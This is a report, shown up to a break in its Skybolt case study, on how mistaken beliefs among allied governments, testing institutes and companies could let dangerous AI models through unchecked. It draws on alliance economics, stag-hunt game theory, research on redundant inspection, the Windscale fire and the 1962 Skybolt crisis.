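# Coordination failures among allies as a source of catastrophic AI risk

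## What a coordination failure among allies is

A coordination failure is a bad outcome that arises because actors with compatible goals hold wrong or mismatched beliefs about each other's knowledge, duties or plans. Allies run this risk whenever they divide work and trust each other to do it. Governments and companies now divide the work of checking powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models for dangers. A mistaken belief about who has checked what could let through a hazard that none of them would knowingly have accepted.

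Suppose a company has built a frontier model, a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable yet built. Two government institutes in allied countries test it before release. The first has good chemists, so it spends its three weeks on chemical weapons and leaves biology to the second, which employs several virologists. But the virologists have seen a draft plan that lists biology beside the first institute's name, so they spend their three weeks trying to get the model to break into computer networks. Both institutes truthfully report that they found nothing alarming, and the company releases the model, which can coach an amateur through growing a dangerous virus.

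Nobody in this example lied, and nobody wanted to release the model regardless of the consequences. One telephone call about who was covering biology would probably have stopped the release. A fair working test for a coordination failure is therefore whether true beliefs about the ally would have prevented the harm. The allies may be governments, armed forces, agencies or companies, with or without a treaty, as long as they share a main goal and expect to rely on one another. Most such failures do limited damage, but a failure is relevant to catastrophic risk when the harm could reach the scale of mass deaths, the collapse of vital services or a lasting loss of human control over AI.

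### Attacks, races and free-riding

An attack by an adversary is not a coordination failure among allies. If a foreign intelligence service steals a model or feeds false data to the people testing it, someone intended the harm, and better understanding among the victims might not have kept the attacker out. A race between rivals doesn't count either. Each competitor skips safety work because it values winning over safety or fears losing more than an accident, and accurate news of the other side's progress may only make it hurry. Many people think races are the larger danger in AI.

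Free-riding is harder to distinguish from coordination failure, because it also happens among allies. Olson and Zeckhauser gave the standard account in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966). Defence is a collective good, because when NATO deters an attack, every member is safer, whether or not it paid. Each ally therefore buys defence only up to the point where one more unit is worth to that ally what it costs. The alliance as a whole would do best to keep buying until the cost of one more unit equals the sum of what it is worth to all the members. Suppose a unit costs 10 and is worth 6 to each of two allies. Together they value it at 12, so they should buy it, but neither will pay 10 for a benefit of 6.

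The burden also falls unevenly. In the simplest version of the model, a large country called Big Atlantis buys as much defence as it wants, and Little Atlantis, which already has more protection than it would have bought, buys none. Among NATO's fourteen members with defence budgets in 1964, Olson and Zeckhauser found a rank correlation of 0.49 between the size of a country's economy and the share of it spent on defence. The United States spent 9.0% and Luxembourg 1.7%. Portugal, though small and poor, spent 7.7%, but it was fighting an independence movement in Angola and so had its own reasons to keep an army.

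Even if the allies in the model know exactly what the others spend and intend, they will provide too little, "however complete the agreement and community of interest among the members". They share a goal, but each has less interest in paying for it than the group as a whole does. Olson and Zeckhauser therefore proposed that members split the cost of each additional unit, as NATO already did for shared depots and pipelines. For those facilities the pattern was reversed, and smaller economies tended to pay a larger percentage of their income.

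The two institutes in the example had the staff and time to run the test, so sharing the cost would not have helped them. Little Atlantis has a different problem, which a telephone call would not solve. The two problems can look identical from outside, because in both cases nobody runs a test that somebody should have run. Telling them apart requires finding out what each ally believed.

### How doubt defeats a shared interest

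Allies can also fail when they agree fully on what they want and each knows its own duties. Game theorists study this with the stag hunt, a story from Rousseau. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they will catch a deer. A hunter who leaves to chase a hare is certain to catch it, but ruins the deer hunt for the rest. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, put illustrative numbers on this choice, and they apply easily to AI.

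Two allies each have a new model ready. Each must decide, without seeing the other's decision, whether to hold its model back for joint tests or release it now. The tests are worthwhile only if both take part. The table shows the payoffs for one ally, and the other's payoffs are the same.

| | The other ally holds | The other ally releases |
|---|---|---|
| Hold for joint tests | 4 | 0 |
| Release now | 3 | 3 |

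Both allies like the top left cell best, and neither can gain by cheating, since releasing while the other holds brings 3 instead of 4. But holding is risky because its value depends on what the other ally does. If an ally thinks its partner will hold with probability *p*, holding is worth 4*p* on average and releasing is worth 3, so holding is the better choice only when *p* is above 75%. An ally that is 70% confident expects 2.8 from holding and will release. An ally that treats its partner's choice as a coin toss expects 2. Once each expects the other to release, both are right to release, since switching to holding alone would leave either of them worse off.

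The stag hunt differs in this respect from the Prisoner's Dilemma, the usual model of a race. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, so reassurance is useless. But repetition can turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a stag hunt. In an example from Skyrms, each round has a 60% chance of being followed by another. A player who cooperates until betrayed earns a total of 7.5 against a partner of the same kind and 4 against a constant defector. A constant defector earns 7 against the first kind of player and 5 against another constant defector. Cooperating is therefore the better choice for anyone who thinks the partner is more than two-thirds likely to cooperate. Rival companies that expect to deal with each other for years may likewise have more reason to cooperate than they think, and some apparent races may be the result of mutual doubt.

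People do get stuck in this game. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) pooled data from eight earlier sets of experiments. In eight sessions, 110 people played games equivalent to the one above, and 60% chose the equivalent of holding in the first round and 56% in the eighth. With six in ten holding, a player who held could expect 2.4, so the majority who held would have done better to release. By the eighth round, the share who held ranged from nobody in some sessions to everybody in others, even though the payoffs were identical. The players were strangers who changed partners and could not talk beforehand. Allies can talk, which ought to help, but how much depends on what the talking achieves.

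Suppose Ally A writes to Ally B that it will hold if B does. B reads the message and welcomes the offer, but A gets no reply. From experience, A puts the chance that the right official in B's government has read the message at 70%. That is below 75%, so A plans to release. B knows that A has no receipt and can work out A's plan, so B plans to release too. Both allies want to hold and both know of the offer, but they lack common knowledge of it. A group has common knowledge of something when everyone in it knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A receipt would settle A's doubt, but B would not know whether the receipt had arrived.

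Nobody works through all of those levels of belief, and under these payoffs nobody has to, since a belief safely above 75% is enough. People reach it most easily when they learn something together and openly. In *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (2014), more participants took the risky joint option when they heard the payoffs over a loudspeaker than when a messenger told both partners the same facts. Two men rowing a boat, an example Skyrms takes from David Hume, have the same advantage without an announcement, because each can see the other's oar. Coordination can also break down in ordinary situations, as when a pedestrian steps out against a red light that every motorist has seen and she has not, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*.

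Coordination gets harder as the number of allies grows. Hume thought that two neighbours could agree to drain a meadow but a thousand could not. If joint tests need every ally to hold, and each partner is independently 95% likely to do so, an ally with five partners can be 77% confident that all of them will. With six partners, its confidence falls to 74% and it should release, even though it has no particular reason to distrust any of them.

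### Double checks that check less

The institutes in the opening example left a gap. Allies can also fail by overlapping, when they check the same hazard and each takes the other's check as reassurance. The figures below are illustrative.

| Who tests | Flaws each tester catches | Flaws that get through |
|---|---|---|
| One careful tester | 90% | 10% |
| Two careful testers, working independently | 90% | 1% |
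| Two testers, each relaxing because the other exists | 60% | 16% |
| Two careful testers using the same test | 90% | 10% |

If two independent testers each catch 90% of flaws, together they miss only 1%. If each relaxes because the other is also testing, and catches only 60%, together they miss 16%. The public would have been safer with one tester who believed nobody else was looking and so missed only 10%. The pair does worse than that lone tester once each catches fewer than about 68% of flaws. If both use the same test, the second tester adds nothing, because both miss the same flaws.

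Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, made this kind of reasoning well known in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to post more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure, and Don Norman, a writer on design, summarised the reasons in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004). Backups often share a weakness, like the three hydraulic lines of a DC-10 airliner that ran through one part of the fuselage and failed together. People take less care when they know that others are checking too. They also take bigger risks when a system feels safer, as when drivers with seat belts drive faster. Norman added the case of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. More than 100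 people had helped review it. Norman suspected that having so many reviewers was part of the reason for the failure, which is plausible but only a guess.

In Sagan's model of shirking, one guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the guards' chances combine as the testers' do, two guards are 84% effective, three do very slightly worse, and six are useless. Two guards let through the same 16% as the relaxed testers in the table, but here the second guard is an improvement because a lone guard is weaker than a lone tester. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, objected that no public data showed the real size of the effect. If each new guard instead cuts the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level, the force never collapses, and if the cut is 5%, protection climbs to nearly 100% and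 stays there as many more guards are added. Bunn also noted that adding guards may make each one more effective, because guards who expect to be outgunned may run, while those with enough colleagues may stand and fight. A later simulation by Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including shared weakness.

Experiments on human checkers suggest that the 16% row is a worst case. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) had volunteers search images for rare targets, either alone or as the first or second of a pair. Second inspectors who could see their partner's marks spent significantly less time searching, while those who could not see them showed no sign of reduced effort. Pairs beat single inspectors under both arrangements. In earlier work that Cymek reviews, pairs who monitored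 a simulated chemical plant at the same time together checked only about as many automated decisions as one person alone. A second checker may well add little, and the result depends a good deal on how much each checker sees of the other's work.

Shirking is close to free-riding. A tester who saves effort to a partner's detriment, knowing the partner won't notice, is free-riding. But if two testers each relax because they honestly believe the other is being thorough, the result is a coordination failure. Their beliefs may once have been true. Local habits can move away from the rules meant to coordinate two organisations, a process the sociologist Scott Snook called practical drift. Each side then keeps trusting a partner that no longer works the way it did.

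### Why allies keep each other guessing

Allies could clear up many of these beliefs by stating plainly what they will do, but they often have reasons not to. Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, described two conflicting fears. Abandonment is the fear that an ally will not honour its obligation. Entrapment is the fear of being dragged into a dispute that matters much more to the ally than to oneself. Snyder credits both concepts to Michael Mandelbaum. A firm promise calms an ally's fear of abandonment, but it may also embolden that ally and so raise the promiser's risk of entrapment. A vague promise keeps some leverage over the ally but leaves it unsure what the promiser will do, and in a stag hunt that uncertainty is what causes cooperation to fail.

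Snyder's main historical example is the decade before 1914. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, wanted to restrain France and Russia without losing them, and to deter Germany without provoking it. He eventually warned Germany that Britain could not stay neutral, but the warning came too late to affect German decisions. Historians disagree about whether a clear stance either way would have prevented the war. Luigi Albertini thought it would have, but A. J. P. Taylor did not.

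The two fears are not equally well founded. According to RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?*, scholars have found no case in which an ally emboldened by an American commitment dragged the United States into war, although concern for allies contributed to its wars in Korea, Vietnam and Libya. Abandonment is currently the greater worry. Rubin (2026), in *High, Dry and Allied*, describes European members of NATO asking whether the United States would defend them at all. This fear harms coordination even where abandonment is rare, because a government that expects its ally to let it down will withhold information and make private arrangements, and the ally will then plan on false assumptions.

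The allies in AI include government testing institutes, ministries, armed forces and companies. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) carry out pre-deployment testing, which means testing a model's dangerous abilities, behaviour and safeguards before release. Ministries may want different things from the same models, and allied armed forces expect to fight side by side using AI systems bought from different suppliers. The companies that build frontier models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compete hard for customers and are allies only in wanting to avoid a disaster. A company that drops a test because it believes a government institute has already run it is part of a coordination failure among allies, whereas dropping the test to beat a competitor to market is racing. Another coordination failure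 is the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic of several well-meaning actors goes ahead and so decides for everyone.

### The choice of cases

This report applies these ideas to nine cases. Four come from nuclear, diplomatic and military history, where secrecy, dangerous technology and partners of unequal strength created conditions much like those in AI. Investigators and historians have had time to establish who believed what in these four. The other five come from cooperation on AI up to December 2026. Their records are thinner, and some of the people involved still disagree about them. In each of the nine cases, the parties shared a main goal, and there is evidence of what they assumed about one another. Because the cases were chosen for their failures, they cannot show how often allies fail. The many occasions when allies did communicate leave little record.

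Several of the cases took place in wartime or under the threat of war. They still count as coordination failures among allies, because an enemy can be the reason for a weapon, a secret or a deadline without causing the mistake that follows. In 2003, American Patriot missile crews shot down allied aircraft. The batteries were there because of Iraq's missiles, but no Iraqi trick led the crews to mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile.

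## The end of Anglo-American nuclear sharing and the Windscale fire, 1943–1957

Britain and the United States built the atomic bomb together and then disagreed about what they had promised each other. In 1946 Congress ended most of the sharing without having seen the agreement it was based on. In 1957 a British plutonium reactor at Windscale, on the Cumberland coast, caught fire while its operators were releasing energy stored in its graphite, a hazard the Americans had discovered first. The secrecy and the fire are connected, but less closely than this sequence of events suggests.

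### An agreement that few Americans had seen

President Roosevelt and Winston Churchill secretly signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943. It merged Britain's bomb project, code-named Tube Alloys, with the American Manhattan Project, under a Combined Policy Committee that also had a Canadian member. The two countries agreed not to use the bomb against each other, or against anyone else without each other's consent. The agreement, as Arneson quoted it for the State Department in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, promised "full and effective interchange" between scientists working on the same problem. But the allies would share information about the design and operation of large plants only under "ad hoc arrangements", and only if doing so brought the bomb sooner. After the war, that clause gave Britain little basis for claiming this information.

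Britain's better claim came from a note of a September 1944 conversation between Churchill and Roosevelt at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park. It provided for "full collaboration" on military and commercial uses after Japan's defeat, unless both governments agreed to stop. Roosevelt died in April 1945. When the British cited the note that June, American officials could not find their copy, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, doubted that the British one was authentic. The American copy turned up years later among the papers of Roosevelt's naval aide, apparently misfiled by someone who did not recognize "Tube Alloys", the British code name for the atomic project.

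In November 1945 President Truman, the new British prime minister Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King of Canada signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation in the field of atomic energy". Attlee thought this covered atomic plants. According to Arneson, Truman replied that it covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him otherwise when he signed. According to a 1956 newspaper report, Papers Past's *Control of Atomic Weapons*, Attlee told Truman that the British had "made it clear in the discussions" that they would build large plants, and that the American refusal had surprised him. Both men may have been telling the truth, since what British negotiators told American officials may not have reached the president. The disagreement emerged only in the spring of 1946, when the Combined Policy Committee tried to turn the phrase into a working agreement. The 2026 limits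 on British testing of American AI models again raised the question of what an ally's promise of cooperation gives access to.

The Americans also had reasons to refuse that better drafting would not have removed. They disliked having plutonium reactors in a country so exposed to attack. They also thought they would have to register a new agreement with the United Nations, which might upset the talks there on international control of the atom. Attlee complained that they cooperated readily on uranium ore, which benefited them, but much less on matters that would benefit Britain. Roitto (2015), in a doctoral thesis on British atomic policy, argues that the Americans seem to have used the issue to strengthen their own position after the war. With a clearer memorandum, Attlee would have known sooner what help to expect, but he probably still would not have got the plans of an American reactor.

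### What Congress knew

Congress knew that Britain had helped. *Statement by Prime Minister Attlee and Former Prime Minister Churchill* (1945), issued on the day of the Hiroshima bombing, described the British contribution. But the Senate had not seen the Quebec Agreement when it took up the bill that became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, usually called the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon. The bill was at first fairly liberal on scientific research. According to the history *The Manhattan Project*, Groves opposed it partly because he thought its security provisions were weak. The version that Truman signed on 1 August 1946 created a class of "restricted data" that officials could not share even with allies.

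McMahon told Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no McMahon Act if the senators had seen the agreement. If so, Congress broke a promise it did not know about because the American government had kept the agreement secret from it. But McMahon was speaking with hindsight to the man who had signed the agreement, and Congress's later actions cast doubt on his claim. In late 1947 the State Department consulted the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy about replacing the wartime agreements. Robert Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, then told the committee that the department had "especially wanted to get rid of" commitments such as the apparent duty to consult Britain before using the bomb. He was glad that the committee, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the White House all knew the American position this time, "as was not formerly the case". Even after Congress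 learned of the agreements, the Act's restrictions stayed in place. Had the senators known in 1946, they might have debated an exception for Britain, but it seems unlikely that they would have given it access to the plutonium plants.

The replacement, a *modus vivendi* of January 1948, allowed exchange in nine areas. Lovett called the terms "heavily loaded in our favor". According to State Department records, one area covered natural uranium reactors, but only designs that used the power they produced. The Windscale reactors released their heat through a chimney, so on a literal reading they did not qualify. That July, American technical staff returned from England and reported that the British were making plutonium, apparently for weapons. The US Atomic Energy Commission asked what this meant for future cooperation. According to State Department minutes, the chairman recalled that plutonium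 production had not come up in the winter's negotiations.

### How graphite stores energy

Attlee set up a committee on the bomb in August 1945, and his government announced its plutonium reactors before Congress passed the McMahon Act. *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1* (Hampshire, 2025) is therefore wrong to date the start of the British programme to the period after the Act. Britain would have built the reactors even without the Act, but the cut-off meant that its engineers had to design them with large gaps in their knowledge. During the war the Americans had let only one of the British team, the physicist James Chadwick, visit their plutonium reactors.

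A reactor of this kind, then called a pile, needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split more uranium. Each Windscale pile used about 2,000 tons of graphite as its moderator, with 3,440 horizontal channels that each held 21 uranium cartridges in aluminium cans. Fans blew air through the channels and up a chimney about 410 feet (120 metres) high.

Graphite consists of carbon atoms in regular layers. Neutrons slow down by colliding with these atoms, and a hard collision knocks an atom out of its place, leaving a hole. The displaced atom lodges between the layers, where it holds extra energy. In cool graphite it cannot easily get back, so stored energy builds up as the reactor runs. Heating the graphite lets the displaced atoms move. When one drops back into a hole, it releases its stored energy as heat, which warms its surroundings and frees more atoms. The physicist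 Eugene Wigner discovered the effect while working on the Manhattan Project, and the stored energy is called Wigner energy.

Operators can use the same process to release the energy safely, by warming the graphite above about 250 °C and letting the energy come out gradually. This procedure is called annealing. A sudden release can overheat the fuel.

Air cooling made this worse in two ways. It kept the graphite too cool in normal operation to anneal itself, as graphite in hotter reactors partly does. It also meant that operators could cool an overheated pile only by blowing air, and therefore oxygen, through it, and that air was then released over the countryside.

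Even so, the British had sensible reasons for choosing air cooling. A water-cooled reactor like those at Hanford, the American plutonium site, needed some 30 million gallons of very pure water a day, and losing the water would have sped up the nuclear reaction. The American rules on distance from towns would have ruled out every site in England and Wales. Christopher Hinton, the engineer in charge of the plutonium factories, also expected air cooling to cut costs by 40%. Copying the Americans was not obviously the safe choice, since Groves told the British in 1946 that he would not be surprised to hear, any morning, that one of the Hanford piles "had gone up".

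Pile No. 1 started up in October 1950 and Pile No. 2 the following June. In May 1952 Pile No. 2 heated up while shut down, and in September Pile No. 1 did the same. Investigators attributed both incidents to Wigner energy. Closing the piles could have delayed the bomb programme by up to four years, so the operators began annealing them instead, starting with Pile No. 2 in January 1953. They first annealed every 20,000 megawatt-days, then every 30,000, then every 40,000. Over time the energy became harder to release, and releasing it took higher temperatures. Scientists from Harwell, the government's atomic research establishment, attended the first two or three anneals and then left the job to the operators.

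### The ninth anneal

The operators shut down Pile No. 1 for its ninth anneal early on 7 October 1957. They turned off the fans and that evening restarted the nuclear reaction at low power to warm the graphite. By 01:00 on 8 October two temperature sensors in the core read 250 °C, and by 04:00 the operators had stopped the reaction. At 09:00 most of the sensors showed falling temperatures. Ian Robertson, the physicist on duty, decided to heat the pile again, and the reaction restarted at 11:00.

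Operators had done this before, but more cautiously. In 1954 and 1955 they waited 24 hours, until every thermocouple reading was falling. In 1956 they went ahead when all but one were falling. This time they waited about seven hours, and only most of the readings were falling. It looks like a small case of practical drift, and no ally was involved.

Through 9 October the graphite stood at around 350 °C, but channel 20/53 reached 405 °C. The operators let in air for short periods to cool it. On 10 October radioactivity rose in the chimney. The operators assumed that a cartridge had burst, as had happened before, and at 13:45 they switched on fans to cool the pile so they could look for it. The fans fed a fire that nobody yet knew about. At about 16:30, with the adjacent channel at 450 °C, they pulled out an inspection plug and saw glowing metal.

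The fire involved about 120 channels. Men in protective suits tried to push the fuel out with steel rods and then with scaffolding poles, which came back red-hot. Carbon dioxide had no effect. At 08:55 on 11 October they turned on the hoses, knowing that water on burning metal might produce hydrogen and blow the reactor open. The fire began to die down only after 10:10, when they shut off the fans. By the afternoon of 12 October the pile was cold.

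Sir William Penney, who led Britain's bomb design, chaired the inquiry. His committee interviewed 37 people and examined 73 exhibits in nine days, and its *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile* was ready on 26 October. It named the second heating, applied "too soon and too rapidly", as the primary cause. *The Nuclear Reactor Accident at Windscale-October, 1957*, a paper on the accident's environmental effects, says that the overheated uranium burst its cans and began to oxidise. Others have suspected one of the lithium-magnesium cartridges that the piles irradiated to make tritium for hydrogen bombs. Later inspections showed that the graphite had not caught fire. In footage kept by Reuters (1957), Penney told an interviewer that both people and equipment had failed.

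### The release and the harm

The fire released an estimated 600 to 740 terabecquerels of iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid gland, as well as caesium, polonium and other radioactive substances. (A terabecquerel is a trillion atomic decays a second.) The 1986 Chernobyl accident released more than 2,000 times as much iodine-131. The authorities did not evacuate the area around Windscale, but for about a month they destroyed milk from some 500 square kilometres of farmland.

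Filters at the top of the chimneys caught much of the radioactive dust. They had been installed because of a misunderstanding about an American reactor. Sir John Cockcroft, the director of Harwell, had visited Oak Ridge in Tennessee and learned that uranium oxide particles had been found near its reactor. He ordered filters for Windscale when one of the chimneys was already 70 feet high, and the engineers called them Cockcroft's Follies. The particles at Oak Ridge were later found to have come from a chemical plant.

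British government experts estimated in 1988 that the fire had probably caused about 100 deaths from cancer over 40 to 50 years, plus 90 non-fatal cases. They calculated these figures by multiplying radiation doses by assumed risks. Epidemiologists have since looked for these cancers without finding them. A 2024 study of people born in Cumbria between 1950 and 1958 found no extra thyroid cancer among those exposed to the iodine as children. Destroying the milk may have prevented these cancers, or the assumed risks may have been too high. But about 70 of the predicted deaths were from polonium, mainly through lung cancer, which a thyroid study cannot test. A few dozen extra lung cancers spread over decades would be almost impossible to detect. The true death toll could be anywhere from close to zero to about 100.

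### What reached Britain, and when

If the loss of sharing caused the fire, the Americans must have known something the British didn't that would have prevented it. The British knew about Wigner energy, the obvious candidate, before they built the piles. Wigner described the effect in print in 1946. British engineers rejected water cooling partly because swelling graphite might block the water channels. William Marley, a Harwell physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, warned that a release of Wigner energy could make a fire worse.

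More information arrived in 1948, in spite of the McMahon Act. Walter Zinn, who ran the Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, told the British that graphite expands across the direction of extrusion, rather than along it. Hinton's engineers recalculated and found that their design would not work. Construction was under way and workers were already machining the blocks, so the engineers had to find a new way of stacking them. In the same year Edward Teller, another Manhattan Project physicist, visited Harwell and warned that a Wigner release might set fire to a fuel rod, which was very close to what happened nine years later. The scientists at Harwell thought the risk was slight compared with the dangers of water cooling.

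The cut-off did harm the British programme. Zinn's information came after the design was fixed, and with fuller access to American data the British might have expected the heating that surprised them in 1952. But by October 1957 they had been annealing the piles for nearly five years, and no American had run these two reactors. On the morning of 8 October, Robertson needed better information about the temperatures inside Pile No. 1.

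The assistant manager had asked for enough thermocouples to show the temperatures throughout the core, but he got 66 for the graphite, about one for every 52 channels, and 20 for the uranium. They were placed where the original design predicted the core would be hottest, but later changes to the fuel had moved the hot spots. Fitting more thermocouples did not require any secret American information.

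Those changes came from the demand for weapons material. *Canada's Plutonium Contribution to Britain's Nuclear Weapons Programme*, excerpts from Margaret Gowing's official history (1974), records that the Chiefs of Staff asked in 1948 for 200 bombs by 1957. A year later Hinton, worried mainly about the plant for extracting plutonium, wrote that the urgency "demands that we take risks which are quite abnormal". In 1955 Churchill committed Britain to a hydrogen bomb, and it soon seemed that a test ban might come before the bomb could be tested. There was no time to build a new reactor to make the bomb's tritium, so the piles had to make it. The first lithium-magnesium rods used for this were half an inch thick. The next were slightly thicker and had two nested aluminium cans with lead between them. From December 1956 the rods were an inch thick and had only one can.

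Some of this pressure goes back to the cut-off, because Britain would have had less reason to rush tritium production at Windscale if it could have got tritium from the United States. But Britain also wanted its own bomb as an end in itself. Penney called it "the discriminative test for a first-class power". The government had turned down an American-backed proposal to build the piles in Canada because Canada would have owned them.

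The loss of sharing was therefore a minor cause of the fire. It explains the late redesign, probably the surprise of 1952 and some of the haste. The early second heating, the shortage of thermocouples and the single-can cartridges had other causes, and correcting any one of these three problems might well have prevented the fire. The most relevant American warning arrived, but the people who received it judged the risk acceptable. Attlee's misreading of Truman was a real coordination failure, but true beliefs about the ally would not have prevented the fire.

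### The agreement of 1958

When the fire broke out, Harold Macmillan, by then prime minister, was trying to persuade President Eisenhower to restore the exchange. Macmillan (1957) told the House of Commons on 8 November that he was anxious to give "the fullest possible information" about the accident. But he published only a less technical version of the Penney report, because he feared that the full text would damage nuclear relations with the United States. The full text stayed secret until 1988. His grandson later suggested that Congress might have blocked the new agreement if it had known what lay behind the accident.

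The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first satellite, a few days before the fire, and the United States now had more use for a capable ally. Congress amended the McMahon Act, and the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958. Unlike the Quebec Agreement, it went to Congress before taking effect. It let the two countries exchange classified information on the design of nuclear weapons and on military reactors, and let Britain buy a complete American submarine reactor. An amendment in 1959, after both Windscale piles had closed permanently, allowed Britain to trade plutonium for American enriched uranium and tritium.

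## The Skybolt missile crisis, 1962

The 1958 agreement gave Britain access to American nuclear technology, and Britain soon relied on it. By 1962 the future of the British nuclear force depended on Skybolt, a missile that the United States was still developing for its own bombers. When the Kennedy administration decided to cancel Skybolt, each government waited for the other to propose a replacement. This led to one of the worst public quarrels between the two countries since the Second World War.

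### Why Britain needed Skybolt

The Royal Air Force's V-bombers had to fly close to their targets, and British planners expected improving Soviet air defences to make this very difficult by the late 1960s. Britain's first solution was Blue Streak, a ground-launched ballistic missile. The government spent about £60 million on it before abandoning it in early 1960. Fixed missiles on a small island would have been easy targets for a surprise attack, and they would have had to stand near towns, where protesters could reach them.

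Skybolt seemed to avoid these problems. A bomber would release it about 1,000 nautical miles from the target, and its rocket motor would fire briefly before the missile coasted the rest of the way. Its accuracy therefore depended on its exact speed and position when the motor stopped, which were harder to get right because it was launched from a moving aircraft. A speed error of one foot per second would make it miss by 1,000 feet. The US Air Force wanted a typical miss of no more than 3,000 feet and missiles in service by 1963. According to the President's Science Advisory Committee's *The Skybolt Air-Launched Ballistic Missile Program* (1960), a Defense Department committee had already concluded that the Air Force could not have all this on schedule, and perhaps not at all.

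### What the 1960 understanding promised

In *Memorandum From President Eisenhower to Prime Minister Macmillan*, from March 1960, Eisenhower agreed to sell Britain Skybolt missiles, without warheads, from 1965 or later. The sale was "necessarily dependent on the successful and timely completion of its development program". In a later memorandum the two defence ministers, Thomas Gates and Harold Watkinson, recorded that the United States would make "every reasonable effort" to finish Skybolt and that Britain intended to order about a hundred if it worked. Neither document specified what Britain would get if Skybolt failed. Eisenhower put off any separate deal on Polaris, the American submarine-launched missile, until NATO had settled its own need for medium-range missiles.

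In December 1962, Macmillan told Kennedy that he was relying on "the gentlemen's understanding" rather than on the terms of the Skybolt offer, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1962). Eisenhower had wanted a base for American Polaris submarines in return for the missiles, and Britain had provided one at Holy Loch in Scotland. Eisenhower's memorandum mentions Scottish ports directly after the missiles and welcomes British help with them "in the same spirit of cooperation", but it doesn't make either depend on the other. An American official reading the documents would have found a conditional offer to sell one type of missile, while Macmillan, who had already handed over the base, thought the Americans owed him a working deterrent.

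### Warnings between 1960 and 1962

In December 1960 Eisenhower's science advisers recommended cancelling Skybolt. Gates kept it going with money from the previous year's budget, and British support was an important reason for its survival. Robert McNamara, who became Kennedy's Secretary of Defense a month later, at first defended the missile in Congress. In October 1961 the Air Force raised its estimate of production costs by $591 million, to $1.27 billion.

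In his reply, *GAM-87A Skybolt Revised Program* (1961), McNamara told the Secretary of the Air Force that there were limits to what the United States should pay for Skybolt. He saw it mainly as a means of destroying air defences. He thought it a poor weapon for retaliating against cities, because the bombers carrying it were unlikely to survive long enough in a war. But the British force was meant mainly to threaten Soviet cities. For McNamara, Skybolt was a supplement to other missiles, and he could drop it if the price rose too far, but the British had no other missile to fall back on.

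Peter Thorneycroft, who succeeded Watkinson in July 1962, visited the United States that September. He later told the House of Commons that the rising cost was causing concern but that he "was assured that American plans assumed delivery of Skybolt" (Hansard, 1962). *Britain Given Ample Warning On Skybolt* (1962), in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, reported that American officials said they had warned Britain repeatedly, including in September. Both accounts could be true if the Americans talked about costs and Thorneycroft took this as the usual complaints about an ambitious weapon.

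Macmillan heard doubts about Skybolt, but he told Kennedy that he had put them down to rumours spread by rival firms or armed services. Britain had scientists at the Douglas company's plant, and Kennedy understood that they had been reporting that the missile's troubles were political rather than technical. Julian Amery, the British aviation minister, visited the plant and came back thinking that the project was in reasonable shape. Thorneycroft suspected that these reports came from Americans who wanted to save the project. If so, the people London relied on to check the missile were passing on the hopes of its builders.

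By early November McNamara wanted to cancel Skybolt. He told Thorneycroft that its future was under review and promised "the fullest consultation" before any decision. The quoted wording comes from Thorneycroft, who was defending himself before a hostile House of Commons. A month then passed without serious talks. McNamara expected the British to consider the alternatives and ask for the one they wanted, probably Polaris. Thorneycroft expected McNamara to offer it, and had a reason not to ask, because requesting a replacement would have made Skybolt easier to cancel.

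On 10 December McNamara explained his plan to Kennedy. The White House's *Last conversation with the President before NATO meeting of December 1962* (1962) lists three offers for the British. They could pay for the rest of Skybolt's development, take an adapted version of Hound Dog, an older American missile, or join a NATO nuclear force run jointly by several countries. McNamara mentioned Polaris only as something to consider later, on condition that it became part of such a force. He did not expect the British to like the three offers "at least at first". He tended to agree with McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, that Britain might never have bought Skybolt anyway. Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, was deeply concerned about the difficulties cancellation would cause the British. Kennedy approved McNamara's plan and said he was not eager to pay much more for a missile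 that only Britain would use.

McNamara met Thorneycroft in London the next day. According to London newspaper reports carried by The Press, the talks became "a grim dogfight", and McNamara was believed to have been shocked by the British reaction and to have telephoned Kennedy. Kennedy had less reason to be surprised, since Rusk had raised the problem in front of him, but on 19 December he told Macmillan that he had not previously realised how the British would react.

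### The bargain at Nassau

Kennedy and Macmillan met at Nassau in the Bahamas from 18 to 21 December. Kennedy offered to split the remaining cost of developing Skybolt, with each country paying about $100 million, which was more than McNamara had offered in London. A few weeks earlier this might have satisfied the British. But McNamara had by then said publicly that the missile would be late, expensive and unreliable, and Thorneycroft could hardly defend it in Parliament. McNamara told the meeting that only 20 to 30% of the missiles were likely to work.

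Macmillan asked for Polaris, arguing that he was only exchanging a lame horse for one that could run. Kennedy answered that these were two different races. He feared that selling Polaris to Britain alone would anger President de Gaulle of France and encourage West Germany to want nuclear weapons too. Macmillan said he would resign if Britain could not remain a nuclear power. He added that Britain could build its own missile submarines, but that this would cause a deep rift with the United States.

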